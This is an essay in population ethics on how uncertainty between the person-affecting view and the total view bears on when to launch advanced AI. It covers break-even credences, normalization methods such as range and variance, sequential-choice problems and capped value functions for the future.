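|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.1 points | 0.04% | 3.5% |
| 1 year | 1 point | Any | 0.2% |
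| 1 year | 4 points | Any | Any |
| 10 years | 0.1 points | 0.4% | 32% |
| 10 years | 1 point | 0.04% | 3.1% |
| 10 years | 4 points | 0.005% | 0.7% |
| 30 years | 0.1 points | 1.0% | 78% |
| 30 years | 1 point | 0.1% | 7.7% |
| 30 years | 4 points | 0.02% | 1.9% |

If AI only improves medicine modestly, even a small credence in the total view is enough to favour delay in almost every case in the table. With radical life extension, someone can have a few percent credence in the total view and still side with people alive today. At the actual death rate, however, the 3.1% threshold falls to about 0.9%, slightly below Greaves and Ord's figure.

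The "any" cases resemble an example in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *How important is population ethics* (2014). Someone can either save 100 million people from malaria for certain or remove a 10% chance of a nuclear war that would kill everyone. With more than 7 billion people alive, preventing the war saves over 700 million on average, so it is the better choice whether or not future generations count. Similarly, if delaying AI reduces the risk by enough, and quickly enough, delay is the better choice whether or not future generations count.

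### Two assumptions that change the result

Δ*p* has to be the net change in extinction risk, including any other dangers that humanity faces while it waits. In the ten-year example, a background risk of 0.05% a year cancels about half the benefit of a safer launch and raises the break-even credence in the small future to about 6%. A background risk of 0.1% a year raises the break-even credence to about 70%, so someone with more than 50% credence in the total view could still prefer to launch now.

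*V* has to be an expected value, so very few people can use the small-future column as it stands. If someone thinks the small future is almost certain but gives the large future a one-in-a-million chance, the future holds about 10^19 life-years on average, and the break-even credence in the ten-year example drops from 3.1% to 0.002%. The large future stops mattering only when its chance is well below one in a billion. Someone who wants to keep the 3.1% figure needs a reason to ignore such small chances or to limit how much a huge future can be worth.

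Small chances of extreme life extension work in the other direction by raising the credence needed to favour delay, but they have much less effect. If AI let people live for a million years, the eight billion alive today could have 8 × 10^15 life-years between them. That is more than the whole small future contains, so such long lives are consistent only with a larger future. If the future is the large one, the ten-year wait still breaks even at a credence of only about 1.6 in 100 million.

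### Choosing a date with divided credence

Most decisions about the pace of AI are about how long to wait, not whether to accept one particular delay. Someone unsure between the two views can choose the launch date *t* that maximizes

E(*t*) + *c* × (*V* / 8 billion) × P(*t*)

Here E(*t*) is the life expectancy of people alive today and P(*t*) is humanity's chance of reaching a safe future, both from the timing models above. Dividing *V* by eight billion puts everything in years per living person, which makes the small future worth 875,000 years.

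The next table assumes a launch risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, and the small future.

| Credence in the total view | Best delay | Launch risk at that date | Life expectancy of people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 years | 18.6% | 910 years |
| 0.01% | 9.9 years | 17.6% | 909 years |
| 0.1% | 14.2 years | 11.2% | 884 years |
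| 1% | 28.3 years | 2.5% | 693 years |
| 10% | 36.4 years | 1.1% | 582 years |
| 50% | 37.4 years | 1.0% | 568 years |
| 100% | 37.6 years | 1.0% | 566 years |

A 1% credence in the total view moves the best launch date two-thirds of the way from the person-affecting view's date to the total view's. Raising the credence from 10% to 100% adds little more than a year to the delay. At 1%, people alive today can expect slightly fewer than the 700 years of life they could expect from an immediate launch, so they lose everything they could have gained from a shorter wait.

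The first few years of delay beyond 9.4 years do little harm to people alive today, because the added safety still nearly makes up for the added deaths, and launch risk is initially falling by about two percentage points a year. With longer delays, each further year does more harm and adds less safety. After 28.3 years, one more year of delay takes about 14.5 expected years from each living person. It also raises humanity's chance of reaching safety by about 0.17 percentage points, which is worth roughly 1,450 years per living person on the total view. At a 1% credence in that view, the gain counts as 14.5 years, equal to the loss.

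If AI added only 20 years of life, a 1% credence in the total view would move the best delay from 19.5 years to 37.5, almost all the way to the best delay under the total view alone. In the large future, a credence of one in a billion would be enough to do this, even if AI added 1,360 years of life.

A lower background risk makes much less difference to someone who mostly doubts the total view than to someone who accepts it. If that risk is 0.01% a year instead of 0.1%, the best delay under the total view rises to 59 years, but someone with 1% credence in that view should wait only about 33 years. At low credence, the interests of people alive today limit the wait much more than the background risk does.

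A person who recalculated every year would launch earlier than the 28-year plan says to. In the model, about half of the people alive today die within those 28 years, so the plan gives their share of the loss no weight in the later years of the wait. The plan counts people born in the meantime only as future people. But once they are born, a decision-maker who still applies the person-affecting view to people alive "now" has to count them in full. If the population stays at eight billion, someone with 1% credence in the total view who keeps recalculating will launch after about 24 years, when the risk is 3.8%.

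A stronger version of this problem, raised by a commenter on Bostrom's paper, does not arise in the basic model. The commenter suggested that if the recommended delay is three years today, it would be three years again next year, and the launch would never come. But the launch risk will have fallen by next year while the target risk stays the same, so the remaining wait gets shorter. The launch date moves only when the decision gives weight to both the person-affecting view and a view that also counts future people, and then it moves earlier.

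### Does a slight concern for future generations settle the matter?

The same commenter argued that even a slight concern for future generations undermines Bostrom's case for speed. The argument starts from a footnote where Bostrom lets the risk of doom stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, under his basic model the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32%. For life expectancy, a 32% chance that everyone dies is as bad as a launch that is certain to kill 32% of people, about 2.5 billion, and gives everyone else very long lives.

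Anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer the certain deaths of 2.5 billion people to the gamble with everyone's life, because the survivors could have descendants and rebuild. Yet most people would find it horrifying to kill that many people so that the rest could live longer. The commenter concluded that the gamble must be even worse, and compared calculating the best date for it to modeling the best time to commit an atrocity.

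Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the consequences are equally good. He added that some egalitarians would object to the very unequal outcomes of random selection, even though it gives people equal chances. This weakens the commenter's argument, because much of the horror probably comes from the idea of someone deliberately killing billions of people, and that reaction doesn't automatically apply to a launch that its developers hope will kill nobody. But someone who judges a launch by life expectancy alone can't use this reply, since both options score the same on that measure.

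The argument is also less precise about timing than it seems. A slight concern for future lives is enough to break an exact tie between two kinds of launch, but it may not be enough to justify a longer wait. In the small future, someone who gives a future life 0.01% of the weight of a present one should add about half a year to the 9.4-year delay. In the ten-year example, the same person should still launch immediately. A slight concern overturns the case for speed only if the future is likely enough to be enormous, and the result then depends mostly on the future's size.

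In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, participants disagreed about how much governments care about future generations. One cited nuclear waste policies, which plan for hundreds of years, as evidence of enormous concern for people not yet conceived. Bostrom answered that governments spend much less on such things than on amenities for the current population, and may on balance take from future generations by leaving them large debts. Neither point bears much on the total view, because someone can want to protect whoever lives near a waste site in 300 years without thinking it good that more people should exist. The same participant gave another example that is more relevant. He thought almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died.

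### What credence people have

No survey seems to have asked philosophers what probability they give the total view. Large surveys of the profession usually ask which positions respondents accept or lean toward. Answers to such a question about population ethics would not supply the credence needed for the formula, because a philosopher who rejects the total view might give it a probability of 30% or one in a thousand.

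The closest evidence concerns the general public. A series of experiments in *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) found that participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. This conflicts with the simplest person-affecting view, which treats creating people as morally neutral. But participants also cared about average well-being, and they thought a population needed more happy people than unhappy ones to be good overall, so few of them seem to have followed the total view consistently.

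Barnett cited less favorable evidence in the discussion of Bostrom's paper. A study by Schubert and colleagues found that people did not judge human extinction to be uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. Barnett took this as a sign that most people are not longtermists. The two findings are compatible, because someone can think it good to create a happy person without giving much weight to the trillions who might live in the distant future.

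Intuitions about cases are also a poor guide to credence. A person might like what the total view implies about creating happy people and still doubt the view because of the Repugnant Conclusion. Even someone who has thought about it for years may be unable to say whether their credence is 1% or 5%. When choosing a date assuming the small future, going from 1% to 5% lengthens the best delay from 28 years to 35, and in the ten-year example the same difference determines whether to wait at all.

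## Giving each theory an equal say

If a year of life is equally valuable on both views, the total view has 45 billion times as much at stake in the large future as the person-affecting view. Someone who finds this unacceptable can still maximize expected choiceworthiness but scale the theories so that those held with equal credence have equal influence. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) call this the principle of equal say in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*.

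They want a method that doesn't favor some moral theories over others. In one of their examples, someone is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001% to a view on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. If saving a life is worth the same on both views, this person should almost never lie, even to save billions of people. They find that perverse. They also give the obvious reply that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly, so a theory on which little is at stake should count for little.

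The strength of that reply depends on the purpose of giving each theory an equal say. Equal say could be a claim about how the theories really compare, or a way to decide when no true comparison exists. It could also be a deliberate correction to a true comparison, as when a society limits the influence of one person with extraordinarily strong preferences. For anyone who accepts that a year of life is worth the same on the total view and the person-affecting view, the relevant purpose is correction.

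MacAskill and colleagues give theories equal say only when the theories cannot be compared. If several theories share a scale, MacAskill and colleagues keep that scale and adjust the whole group against the remaining theories. The total view could therefore still overwhelm the person-affecting view under their procedure.

### Range and variance

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a principle of equity among moral theories in 2000. In each decision, the best option gets the same value on every theory, and so does the worst. If *v*(A) is the value of option A on a theory, its rescaled value is

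(*v*(A) − *v*min) / (*v*max − *v*min)

*Range normalization* rescales each theory's scores so that its best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. Lockhart compared it to an election in which every vote counts equally, however strongly the voters feel.

Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, calls the principle arbitrary because one could equate the distance from average to best instead of the distance from worst to best. The economist Amartya Sen had made a similar complaint about comparing people's preferences in this way, and his alternative amounts to equating the distance from worst to average.

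Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that some of these methods give theories more equal influence than others. For example, one theory might hold that most options are about equally good and a few are terrible, while a second reverses all its judgments. The two should have equal influence, but equating the distance from the average option to the best gives the first much more, and Sen's alternative favors the second.

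Range normalization treats these two theories alike but has a different fault. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which value ranges from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save this person's family. Range normalization makes the lie as bad on the second theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the first, so the person should tell the truth, even if their credence in the ban were only 0.000001%. The ban has this influence because it puts almost every option at one of two extremes, and range normalization ignores how options are spread between the best and the worst.

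*Variance normalization* takes every option into account. The rescaled value of A is

(*v*(A) − μ) / σ, where σ² = Σ *w*(B) × (*v*(B) − μ)²

Here μ is the average value of the options on the theory, and *w*(B) is the weight given to option B, with the weights adding up to 1. The variance σ² is the average squared distance from μ, and its square root σ is the standard deviation. Dividing by σ gives every theory the same spread. If all options are equally good on a theory, both methods leave it unchanged, since rescaling it would mean dividing by zero.

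There are two formal arguments for giving theories equal variance. In the first, a theory that values all options equally has no influence, because it never affects a decision. If each option's value is a coordinate, every theory is a point in space, and its influence can be measured by its distance from the nearest theory with no influence. When the options are weighted equally, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's values, so theories at equal distances have equal variance.

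The second argument adapts the idea of voting power, the chance that one vote decides an election. It starts from complete uncertainty about how credence will be divided among theories. Theories have equal say if a tiny increase in credence in any one of them improves the expected result by the same amount, as judged by that theory. MacAskill and colleagues report that only variance normalization meets this condition when the same scale is used to make the decision and to measure the improvement. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also derive range normalization from a version of the first argument, but they find the assumptions that lead to variance more natural and tentatively favor it.

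### The ten-year example

If the only options are launching now and waiting ten years, each is best on one view and worst on the other. Both methods then give the two views equal stakes, so the break-even credence is 50%. The person follows whichever view they think more likely, whether the future holds 7 × 10^15 life-years (the small future) or 10^25 (the large one).

Adding a third option, certain extinction now, changes this. The table shows the values in the large future, where the years of people alive today are too few to affect the total view's figures. The three options have equal weight.

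| | Launch now | Wait | Extinction now | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting view (years per person) | 1,330 | 1,056 | 0 | 1,330 | 573 |
| Total view (% of the future's value) | 95 | 96 | 0 | 96 | 45 |

By range, waiting loses 274 / 1,330 = 0.206 on the person-affecting view and gains 1 / 96 = 0.0104 on the total view. The break-even credence *c* is where *c* × 0.0104 = (1 − *c*) × 0.206, which gives

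*c* = 0.206 / (0.206 + 0.0104) ≈ 95%

By variance, the loss is 274 / 573 = 0.478 and the gain is 1 / 45 = 0.022, so

*c* = 0.478 / (0.478 + 0.022) ≈ 96%

The thresholds are so high because waiting would make people alive today lose about a fifth of everything they have at stake, while one percentage point of extinction risk is only about a hundredth of what is at stake under the total view. The rounded figures are the same for the small future. When the common unit was a year of life, the thresholds were 3.1% in the small future and one in 45 billion in the large one.

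The choice of statistic hardly matters here. Sepielli's alternative gives 94% and Sen's gives 96%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also consider the average distance from the median option and the average distance between pairs of options, and both give 95%, the same as the range.

The choice of options matters far more. We can see this by adding a fourth option, never launching, which gives people alive today 40 years each. Its value on the total view depends on whether humanity can have the large future without advanced AI. The next table again assumes the large future and weights every option equally.

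| Options counted besides launching now and waiting | Break-even by range | Break-even by variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Certain extinction | 95% | 96% |
| Never launching, if the large future is still possible | 52% | 52% |
| Never launching, if only the small future is possible | 95% | 96% |
| Certain extinction and never launching, if the large future is still possible | 95% | 95% |
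| A launch now that lets people live for a million years | 0.03% | 0.03% |

If humanity can reach the large future without AI, never launching is the best option on the total view, because it removes the 4% or 5% risk. The total view's values then run from 95% to 100%, so one percentage point is a fifth of the range. The loss to people alive today is also about a fifth of their range, so the threshold is close to 50%. If humanity needs AI to reach the large future, never launching is almost as bad as extinction on the total view, and the threshold returns to 95% or 96%.

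The last row shows that an extra option can also lower the threshold. A launch with the same 5% risk that let people live for a million years would give each person 950,000 expected years, making a loss of 274 years tiny by comparison. On the total view, the extra years barely count compared with the large future, so the whole range is still one percentage point of risk.

The variance-based thresholds also depend on the weights. The table shows how the 96% figure changes when certain extinction gets less weight and the other two options split the rest equally.

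| Weight on certain extinction | Break-even by variance |
|---|---|
| One third | 96% |
| 1% | 94% |
| 0.1% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 68% |
| One in a million | 50% |

If the theories are normalized by range, the threshold stays at 95% however little weight extinction gets, and drops to 50% only if extinction is left off the list of options. Even after a person decides whether their credence in the total view is 60% or 90%, the answer still depends on how much weight they give an option that nobody would choose.

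### Which options should count

Sepielli's first objection to Lockhart's principle is that the ranking of two options can depend on what other options are available. In the ten-year example, someone with 70% credence in the total view should, under the principle, wait if the only alternative is launching now. But if certain extinction is also available, they should launch now, even though extinction is the worst option on both views.

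A second objection is that the principle compares theories inconsistently, because the comparison depends on which options are available. With two options, one percentage point of extinction risk on the total view counts as much as 274 years of life per person on the person-affecting view. If we scale each theory by its range (the gap between its best and worst options), adding a third option of certain extinction cuts this to about 14 years, although nothing about the future or the people alive today has changed.

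MacAskill and colleagues answer that the method is consistent if people use it only to choose between theories that cannot be compared, because using it then implies nothing about how those theories compare. This answer doesn't help someone who thinks the total view and the person-affecting view share a scale. It also doesn't address the reversal in the first objection. MacAskill and colleagues aren't sure how serious such reversals are, but they accept them because they think the alternative has worse problems.

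The alternative is to set one scale for all decisions, based on every choice a person might face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this the broad approach, while the narrow approach uses only the options at hand. They propose averaging the variance over all possible sets of options, weighting each set by the probability the person would give it before seeing any evidence.

They prefer the broad approach for two reasons. It allows a decision to matter more on one theory than on another, as a lie might matter a great deal to a Kantian and hardly at all to a utilitarian. It also avoids circular preferences. Under the narrow approach, someone with equal credence in three theories can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A when choosing between two options at a time. This happens if the theories rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, since two of the three theories then support each of those preferences.

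MacAskill and Ord nevertheless lean toward the narrow approach in their book with Bykvist, partly because it is more practical. People can list the options in front of them, but few could say how the ten-year wait compares with every choice they might ever have faced.

Even then, the result depends on what counts as one option. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with four options in which two theories both have a variance of 54. If one option is split into two that differ in no morally relevant way, such as flicking a switch to the left or to the right, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and the theory with the larger variance loses influence. They propose dividing the original option's weight between the two new ones, which leaves the variances unchanged. This works only if there is a good reason for the original weights. In the ten-year example, the choice of weights can move the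 threshold anywhere between 50% and 96%.

The broad approach has a further problem with the total view, which puts no upper limit on value, so the range is infinite. The variance is also infinite if each tenfold increase in value comes with a tenth of the weight. For the variance to be finite, the weight on extremely large populations has to fall by more than a factor of 100 for each tenfold increase in value, and someone who takes the large future seriously may not want to give it so little weight.

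Using a different statistic would not remove the dependence on options. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online post about joint work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, reports that no method of this kind can make the choice between two options independent of the other options while also respecting unanimous preferences and preventing any one theory from always determining the choice.

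### When swamping can still occur

Greaves and Ord argue that giving each theory an equal say makes it much harder for the total view to swamp its rivals, though it still can under some versions of this approach and in more complicated circumstances. They leave out the calculations because the result depends on the statistic, the options counted and the weights. They consider it an open question whether the total view would prevail in realistic decisions about extinction under variance normalization.

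Swamping can happen when a decision is unusually important on one theory and unusually trivial on another. Suppose a different delay lowered the risk of extinction by the same one percentage point but took only one day of life, on average, from each person alive today. If each theory's range includes certain extinction, that day is about two millionths of the person-affecting view's range, while the reduction in risk is still worth about a hundredth of the total view's. A credence of 0.02% in the total view is then enough to favor waiting.

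The broad approach can also let the size of the future dominate the decision again. Suppose a person's starting probabilities gave almost no weight to choices affecting more than about 10^16 life-years, and the person then learns that a decision about AI affects 10^25. The decision's stakes on the total view rise by a factor of about a billion, but the starting probabilities still set the scale. The total view could then outweigh the person-affecting view much as it does on a common scale. Someone who had expected such decisions from the beginning would divide by a larger standard deviation, and might reach the opposite conclusion with the same credences and evidence today.

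### The objection that stakes should count

Giving each theory an equal say may also remove differences that ought to matter. Sepielli (2006), in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, objected that Lockhart's principle treats theories equally even when a decision matters much more according to one theory than another. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, extends this objection to normalization in general.

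Baker imagines someone with equal credence in two outlooks. One is Peter Singer's, under which people with money to spare must make large sacrifices to help those in desperate need. The other is Dudeism, a philosophy modeled on the main character of the film *The Big Lebowski*, which advises people to take it easy. Intuitively, this person should put much more time and money into helping others than into bowling. But normalization gives Dudeism the same influence as Singer's view, even though much less seems to be at stake under Dudeism.

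If each theory gets an equal say and the only options are launching AI now or waiting, the break-even credence is 50% whether waiting takes a day or 274 years from each person's life. Someone with 51% credence in the person-affecting view should therefore refuse to give up a day of each person's life to save 10^23 future life-years on average. That seems at least as hard to accept as the swamping that equal say was meant to prevent.

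Including other options makes the method more sensitive to stakes, but only as measured by each theory's own standards. If AI added 20 years to people's lives instead of 1,360, they would lose about 80 times fewer life-years from the ten-year wait. Yet with certain extinction included as an option, the threshold by range would fall only from 95% to 85%, because people alive today would also have much less to lose in total.

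The broad approach recognizes high-stakes decisions, but only by comparison with other decisions on the same theory. It cannot account for the intuition that morality as a whole is more demanding if Singer is right than if Dudeism is. Someone who thinks no such comparison exists could reply that this intuition is mistaken. That is hard to believe, and it is even harder to believe that the total view and the person-affecting view can't be compared, because they agree about the value of life for people alive now.

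Baker's objection is therefore strong when equal say would replace a common scale that people already accept. It is weaker when no such scale exists, because a person who has to decide needs some way to weigh the theories. Baker concludes that it is hard for expected choiceworthiness to avoid fanaticism while remaining sensitive to stakes, and suggests that a method with an entirely different structure might do better.

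### A series of choices that is worse on every theory

In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) argues that methods that avoid comparing values across theories can lead a person to make a series of choices that is worse according to every theory they take seriously. His example begins with a person who has equal credence in two theories and will soon get news that makes one of them more likely.

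The same structure can arise in a decision about AI. Suppose a government gives equal credence to the person-affecting view and the total view, and is waiting for a philosophical report that will raise its credence in one of them to 60%, though it doesn't know which. Depending on the result, it will face one of two choices, each between a policy that follows the favored view and a compromise.

| Report favors | Policy | Value on the person-affecting view | Value on the total view |
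|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting view | Follow that view | 5 | 1 |
| Person-affecting view | Compromise | 4 | 4 |
| Total view | Follow that view | 1 | 5 |
| Total view | Compromise | 4 | 4 |

The numbers are comparable within a column but not across columns. Because each choice has only two options, range and variance normalization both give the theories equal stakes, and the theory with 60% credence determines the choice. The government will follow whichever view the report favors.

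Before the report arrives, the government can work out how good this plan is on each view. If the person-affecting view is true, there is a 60% chance that the report will favor it, so the plan is worth

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4

Compromising in both cases is worth 4. The calculation for the total view gives the same two numbers. So the government knows in advance that compromising is better on both views, yet if it uses normalization, it will decide against compromising at each point. In general, if the report changes the credences by ε, the plan is worth 3 + 4ε on each view, which is less than 4 whenever ε is below one quarter.

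In the first version, the report determines which choice the government faces, which may seem odd. Gustafsson gives a second version in which chance selects the choice after the report arrives. Each choice is between an option worth 7 on one theory and 1 on the other, and an option worth 6 on both. If the report moves the credences to 60% and 40%, following the more likely theory has an expected value of 5.3 on each theory before the report arrives, while always compromising has a value of 6.

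One reply is that the government should choose a plan before the report arrives and stick to it. If it normalized over complete plans, it would choose to compromise in both cases. Gustafsson objects that this gives special importance to one moment in the past. Once the report has arrived, it is hard to see why the best choice should depend on a plan for a situation that can no longer happen.

Another reply is to adopt the broad approach. If the scale stays fixed, the government can weigh a gain of 1 on one view against a loss of 3 on the other the same way before and after the report. Suppose a unit counts equally on both views. After a report that favors the person-affecting view, following that view is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 and compromising is worth 4, so the government compromises. Gustafsson accepts that any fixed exchange rate, even an arbitrary one, prevents the problem.

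He doubts that starting probabilities are a good way to set the rate, because it seems implausible to him that what a conscientious person should do today depends on the probabilities they began with. He also agrees with another critic that the weights are an ad hoc addition to the method. A government would find it even harder to identify its starting probabilities, since its members change and never agreed on any. It could choose a fixed rate instead, but that wouldn't guarantee each theory equal influence in any particular decision, so the total view might again decide the pace of AI even if the government had very low credence in it.

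## Capping the value of the future

A limit on how good the future could be would let the total view keep its common scale with the person-affecting view and still have less at stake. A *bounded* value function sets such a limit. One simple version gives *n* future life-years the value

v(*n*) = *K*(1 − e^(−*n*/*K*))

where *K* is the cap. As in Hurka's variable-value theories, each addition counts for less than the one before, and the total never passes the ceiling. When *n* equals *K*, the future has reached 63% of the cap, and one more life-year adds only 37% of what the first one did.

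### How low the cap has to be

Suppose someone divides their credence between the person-affecting view and a capped view, which counts people alive today in full and applies the cap only to future people. If the future is much larger than the cap, it is worth about *K*, so lowering the risk of extinction by Δ*p* gains Δ*p* × *K*. With credence *c* in the capped view and a loss of *L* to people alive today, launching now is better when

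*K* < *L* / (*c* × Δ*p*)

At 50% credence, the cap in the ten-year example has to be below 2.2 × 10^12 / (0.5 × 0.01) = 4.4 × 10^14 life-years, which a population of eight billion would live in 55,000 years. With a cap at that level, the small future's value is within one part in eight million of the maximum, so the large future, which is 1.4 billion times bigger, is worth hardly any more. If the cap also covered people alive today, it would have to be half as high, because their loss would count for almost nothing on the capped view once the future's value was close to the cap.

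A view with 50% credence that determines the decision is not really swamping the other views. A higher cap is enough to stop a less probable view from determining it. The table gives the highest cap, in years of life for a population of eight billion, that still favors launching now in the large future.

| Credence in the capped view | Model's death rate | Actual death rate | AI adds only 20 years of life |
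|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55,000 | 16,000 | 650 |
| 10% | 275,000 | 81,000 | 3,300 |
| 1% | 2.8 million | 810,000 | 33,000 |

The caps in the last column are hard to believe. Few people would think that 650 more years of human life would contain nearly all the good the future could hold.

### What could justify a cap

A cap chosen only to produce the desired launch date would be arbitrary, but intuitions about gambles give some support for a cap. An essay in *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), written with Fin Moorhouse, describes a "common-sense utopia", a society without today's worst flaws and with plenty of what people now want, but confined to the solar system. On views that value resources in proportion to their quantity, this utopia is far worse than a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a nearly ideal future across many galaxies and a 99.999% chance of extinction. Anyone who finds that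 absurd has a reason to think the utopia's value is already a good part of the way to the cap. In one of the essay's illustrations, it is 80% of the way.

If the small future, a million years on Earth, achieved 80% of the possible value, *K* would be about 4.3 × 10^15 life-years. The break-even credence for the large future in the ten-year example would then be about 5%, compared with one in 45 billion without a cap. With the cap, a one-in-a-million credence in the large future would no longer be enough to justify waiting, but a 10% credence would.

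The formula also makes the value of a life depend on how many other people exist. With a cap of 4.4 × 10^14, a year of life for one more person in the small future is worth an eight-millionth of what it would be if almost nobody else lived. Baker cites Bradley Monton's objection that we can always imagine a decision benefiting more orphans, each of whom matters as much as those already counted. Baker agrees that the importance of someone's well-being does not depend on anyone else's. The objection is powerful because an orphan's suffering stays the same when a distant population grows.

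Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill based on joint work with Tarsney, gives a reason why extra lives might add less value. It compares a world full of excellent and very different lives with a world of the same size in which everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in the first. The second world has more well-being, but the first seems better. If variety matters in itself, near-copies of existing lives or experiences are worth less as they accumulate. The draft pictures the possible kinds of experience as a color wheel lit by lamps. Each good experience is a lamp that brightens its own point and the area around it, but it adds little where the wheel is already bright. Because the wheel has a finite area and each part has a maximum brightness, there is a limit to how good a world can be.

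This is a better reason for a cap than a wish to avoid swamping, but the resulting cap is probably far too high to prevent swamping. MacAskill prefers a version on which value rises almost in proportion to well-being until near-copies are extremely numerous. In one of his examples, it takes at least 10^36 copies of a single type to get more than halfway to the maximum value for that type. The large future contains 10^23 lives, or about 3 × 10^32 seconds of experience. Even if all those seconds were identical, their value would still grow almost in proportion to their number, and the case for waiting would be about as strong as on the total view.

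In a reply to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill says he is not claiming that the saturation view is better than the total view. He also answers Thornley's objection that replacing identical lives with varied ones makes some people worse off and benefits nobody. MacAskill compares this to choosing a life of many wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best moment. Some moments are then less good than they could have been, but the life as a whole is richer. The comparison helps only if separate people relate to each other much as moments within a life do, and Thornley's objection gives reason to doubt that.

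### The whole universe or humanity's part of it

The most natural cap applies to the value of the whole universe. But the universe is probably much larger than the part astronomers can observe, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think it very likely contains a vast number of other civilizations. Humanity can then change the total value by only a tiny fraction. Over a range that small, a smooth curve is almost a straight line, so each good thing humanity adds counts for about as much as the last, as it would without a cap.

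Suppose other civilizations contain 10^34 life-years and the cap is also 10^34. Each life-year on Earth then adds about 37% of what it would add in an otherwise empty universe, whether it belongs to someone alive today or in the distant future, so the large future is still 1.4 billion times as valuable as the small one. If a year of life for someone alive today has the same value on this view and the person-affecting view, the break-even credence remains one in 45 billion.

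Lowering the universe-wide cap to 4.4 × 10^14 would not help, because other civilizations would already have filled it. Under the capped view, the deaths of everyone on Earth would then count as almost no loss. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, object to this dependence on distant places. They argue that finding a way to transform the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty could not plausibly have trivial value just because things had gone very well in remote galaxies long ago.

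An infinite universe makes the problem worse. One reader of the reply to comments noted that every possible kind of experience might already occur infinitely often, which would leave nothing for anyone to add. Forethought's draft acknowledges that this may be true of the actual world and suggests counting further good lives as infinitely small improvements, enough to break ties between otherwise equal options.

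Caps can also make people pay attention to improbable scenarios, even though they were meant to prevent this. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose records describe a long and happy past. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are accurate. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if a conspiracy had faked the records to hide a terrible history. A capped view can favor the second policy, because a world with a wonderful past is already so close to the cap that further benefits add almost no value.

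The alternative is to cap only the difference humanity makes. Distant civilizations then no longer affect the calculation, and a cap of 4.4 × 10^14 could work as intended. But this kind of cap can favor an option that gives the world worse prospects. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that depends on a coin toss. The table shows how good the world is in each case, where *x* is a positive amount.

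| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 20 + *x* |

Both options give a 50% chance of 10. Option A gives a 50% chance of 20, and option B gives a 50% chance of something better than 20. B therefore offers at least as good a chance as A of reaching any level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. (B *stochastically dominates* A.)

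If we measure the difference each option makes, however, A adds 10 for certain, while B adds nothing on heads and 20 + *x* on tails. With a cap of 10 on that difference, the formula gives A a value of 6.3. B's value is always below 5, because B has only a 50% chance of adding anything, and whatever it adds counts for less than 10. A is therefore better under the capped view, even if *x* is a trillion.

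Greaves and her coauthors conclude that someone who makes this choice is not motivated purely by wanting the world to be better. They leave open whether other moral considerations could justify it. A government might defend a cap as a limit on how much future generations can ask of people alive today, but it would then have to argue from fairness or obligation. It could no longer rely on the claim that very large futures are not much better than moderately large ones.

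### Good lives and bad lives

So far the future has contained only good lives. If it also contains bad ones, a capped view can cap the good and the bad separately and then subtract, or subtract first and cap the result. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to a future with 5 units of good and none of bad. With a cap of 3, the two methods disagree:

| | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, 0 bad |
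|---|---|---|
| Capped separately | 2.04 | 2.43 |
| Capped jointly | 2.85 | 2.43 |

Capping good and bad separately gives rare suffering enormous importance in a very large future. Suppose one life-year in a billion is as bad as each of the others is good. That makes 10^16 bad life-years, enough to reach a separate cap of 4.4 × 10^14. The good and the bad then cancel out, leaving the future worth almost nothing, so lowering the risk of extinction gains almost nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a civilization spread across 10^22 stars in which only one part in 10^22, or one star system's worth, is bad. If one star system's worth of good is at least halfway to the cap, the same amount of bad is enough to rule out a mostly great future.

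They doubt that there is any limit to how bad the future could be. Without such a limit, the large future in this example is worth about −10^16 life-years, so reducing extinction risk by one percentage point does about 10^14 life-years of harm. The capped view would then favor launching now by a margin more than 40 times the gain to people alive today. This margin would grow with the size of the future, so capping only the value of good lives can replace swamping in favor of delay with swamping in favor of speed.

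Putting a floor under the value of the future creates its own problem. If the world already contains enough suffering to be near the floor, adding a vast amount more makes almost no difference to its value. Forethought's draft calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and treats the way its view handles very bad worlds as the strongest argument against that view.

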